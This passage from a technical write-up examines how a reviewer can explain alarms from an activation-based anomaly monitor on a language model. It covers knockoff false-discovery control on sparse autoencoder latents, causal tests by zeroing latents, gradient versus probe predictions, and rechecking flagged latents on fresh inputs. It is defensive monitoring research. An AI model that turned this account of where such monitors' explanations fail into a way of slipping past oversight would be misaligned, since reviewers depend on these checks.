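A latent that adds no information about sentiment is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below −τ therefore estimates how many uninformative latents have scores above τ. The same reasoning is used to control the false discovery rate in a batch of conformal p-values, with calibration inputs in place of knockoffs.

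The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed it. By the formula, at most 11 latents scored below −0.158.

The 10% guarantee requires knockoffs with the right distribution, and these probably did not have it. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution with an estimated covariance matrix, but SAE latents are far from Gaussian. The third-highest-scoring latent, for example, was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to tell from the original, and exchanging the two would change the joint distribution. The true false discovery rate could therefore be above 10%. Shuffling the sentiment labels would be a simple check, since a valid procedure should select one or more latents in at most 10% of shuffles.

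Some of the paper's other conclusions are overstated. It describes the 75% of latents that failed the threshold as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can fail because its signal is weak or because another latent carries the same information. It also treats the most negative scores as signs of misleading latents, although uninformative latents produce negative scores by chance. Finally, it reports that the selected latents' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the others' scores, but selecting the highest scores would produce a gap of this kind even in pure noise.

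Knockoffs are hard to use after an alarm, because the classifier needs many labelled examples of both outcomes and a single anomalous input can't supply them. The first step also discards more than 98% of the latents, including most of the rarely active ones that an anomaly detector might flag. Because of the 1 in the numerator, at a 10% target the method selects either no latents or at least ten, so it can't select a single latent even when the anomaly involves only one.

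### Does changing a flagged latent change the output?

A latent can have a real association with a behaviour without causing it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two activations are always equal on natural inputs, but the output depends only on the second. Either one predicts the output perfectly, yet changing the first has no effect. Because the two never differ on natural inputs, observation alone cannot show which one affects the output.

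Guo and colleagues tested how common this problem is with four language models, ranging from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, and 11 tasks such as recalling facts and simple arithmetic. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A feature-importance method called FDFI had selected 39 latents for this task. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was larger. They picked this example after seeing the results, so the overall figures are better evidence.

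One study compared two ways of predicting how setting a latent to zero changes a model's output. The first uses a linear probe fitted to the latent's activation and the model's output. The second multiplies the planned change in activation by the gradient, which measures how quickly the output responds to a small change in activation. Among latents whose removal had any effect, the gradient method predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17–35%.

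The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. They read only the last token of the prompt. On three of the four models, 29–37% of the selected latents had an effect according to the gradient but almost none according to the probes, and nearly all of these latents never fired on the last token.

The difference also affects which latents a researcher would choose. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues pushed the activation along the directions of different latents, each time by the latent's highest observed activation, to find the one with the largest effect. The gradient ranked that latent first in 16 comparisons, FDFI in three, and the size of the probe's coefficient in one. In another test, they chose up to ten latents per task and set them to zero on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation,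 rank tests or probe coefficients for every combination of model and task, and larger effects than FDFI's sets on three of the four models. But the gradient is reliable only for limited changes, and its predictions were mostly far off at five times a latent's highest activation.

These discovery scores used the model's output. An anomaly score usually measures only how unusual the activations are, so there is even less reason to expect that a flagged latent caused the behaviour that worries the reviewer. The reviewer can test whether it did by setting the latent to its normal value and running the model again.

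Interventions also have limits. Ordinary latents affect the output too, so an effect doesn't make a latent anomalous. Testing all 16,000 latents and reporting the one with the largest effect would be another search. A latent with no effect may still be part of the cause if another route through the network can produce the same output without it.

### Checking the list on fresh inputs

Zimek and colleagues advise testing a hypothesis on different objects from those that suggested it, and this applies to explanations as well as alarms. If the reviewer can get another input of the same kind, the ten latents on the first list become hypotheses fixed in advance, and only those ten need testing.

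In the example with 16,000 latents, a Bonferroni correction for ten tests at a 1% level gives a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations instead of 4.85. The chance that any of the nine noisy latents passes on the fresh input is about 0.9%. If the real latent's true shift is 6 standard deviations, it passes almost every time. A latent with a shift of 4 would pass 82% of the time, but it would exceed the original scan's threshold on only 20% of inputs.

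It is difficult to decide which inputs are of the same kind. Dang and colleagues describe two unusual photographs of a face that have similar normal photographs as neighbours. One stands out around the mouth and the centre of the face, and the other around the eyes because of glasses. A reviewer who tested the first photograph's features on the second would reject a correct explanation. For a monitor, requests from the same account or copies of the same attack are better candidates than inputs that only raised an alarm on the same day.

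Fresh inputs can confirm that a latent activates on a certain kind of input, but not that it is related to misbehaviour. If a harmless Welsh prompt raises an alarm because of a latent for Welsh, other Welsh prompts will activate that latent too. To separate the language from the behaviour, the reviewer also needs Welsh prompts on which the model behaved well.

For a one-off event, there are no fresh inputs on which to check the flagged latents. Rerunning the same prompt doesn't help, because the model computes essentially the same activations and the same noisy latents return to the top of the list. Paraphrases do change the activations, but the reviewer has to guess what made the prompt unusual to decide which parts to keep. If a flagged latent doesn't activate on the paraphrases, either it was noise or the rewording removed the cause.

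The reviewer can still name any latent that exceeds the threshold for the whole search, and can intervene on it if someone saved the prompt. But if the anomaly consists of small shifts in 1,000 latents, none of them is likely to exceed that threshold, and the reviewer can't tell from a single input which ones the anomaly affected.
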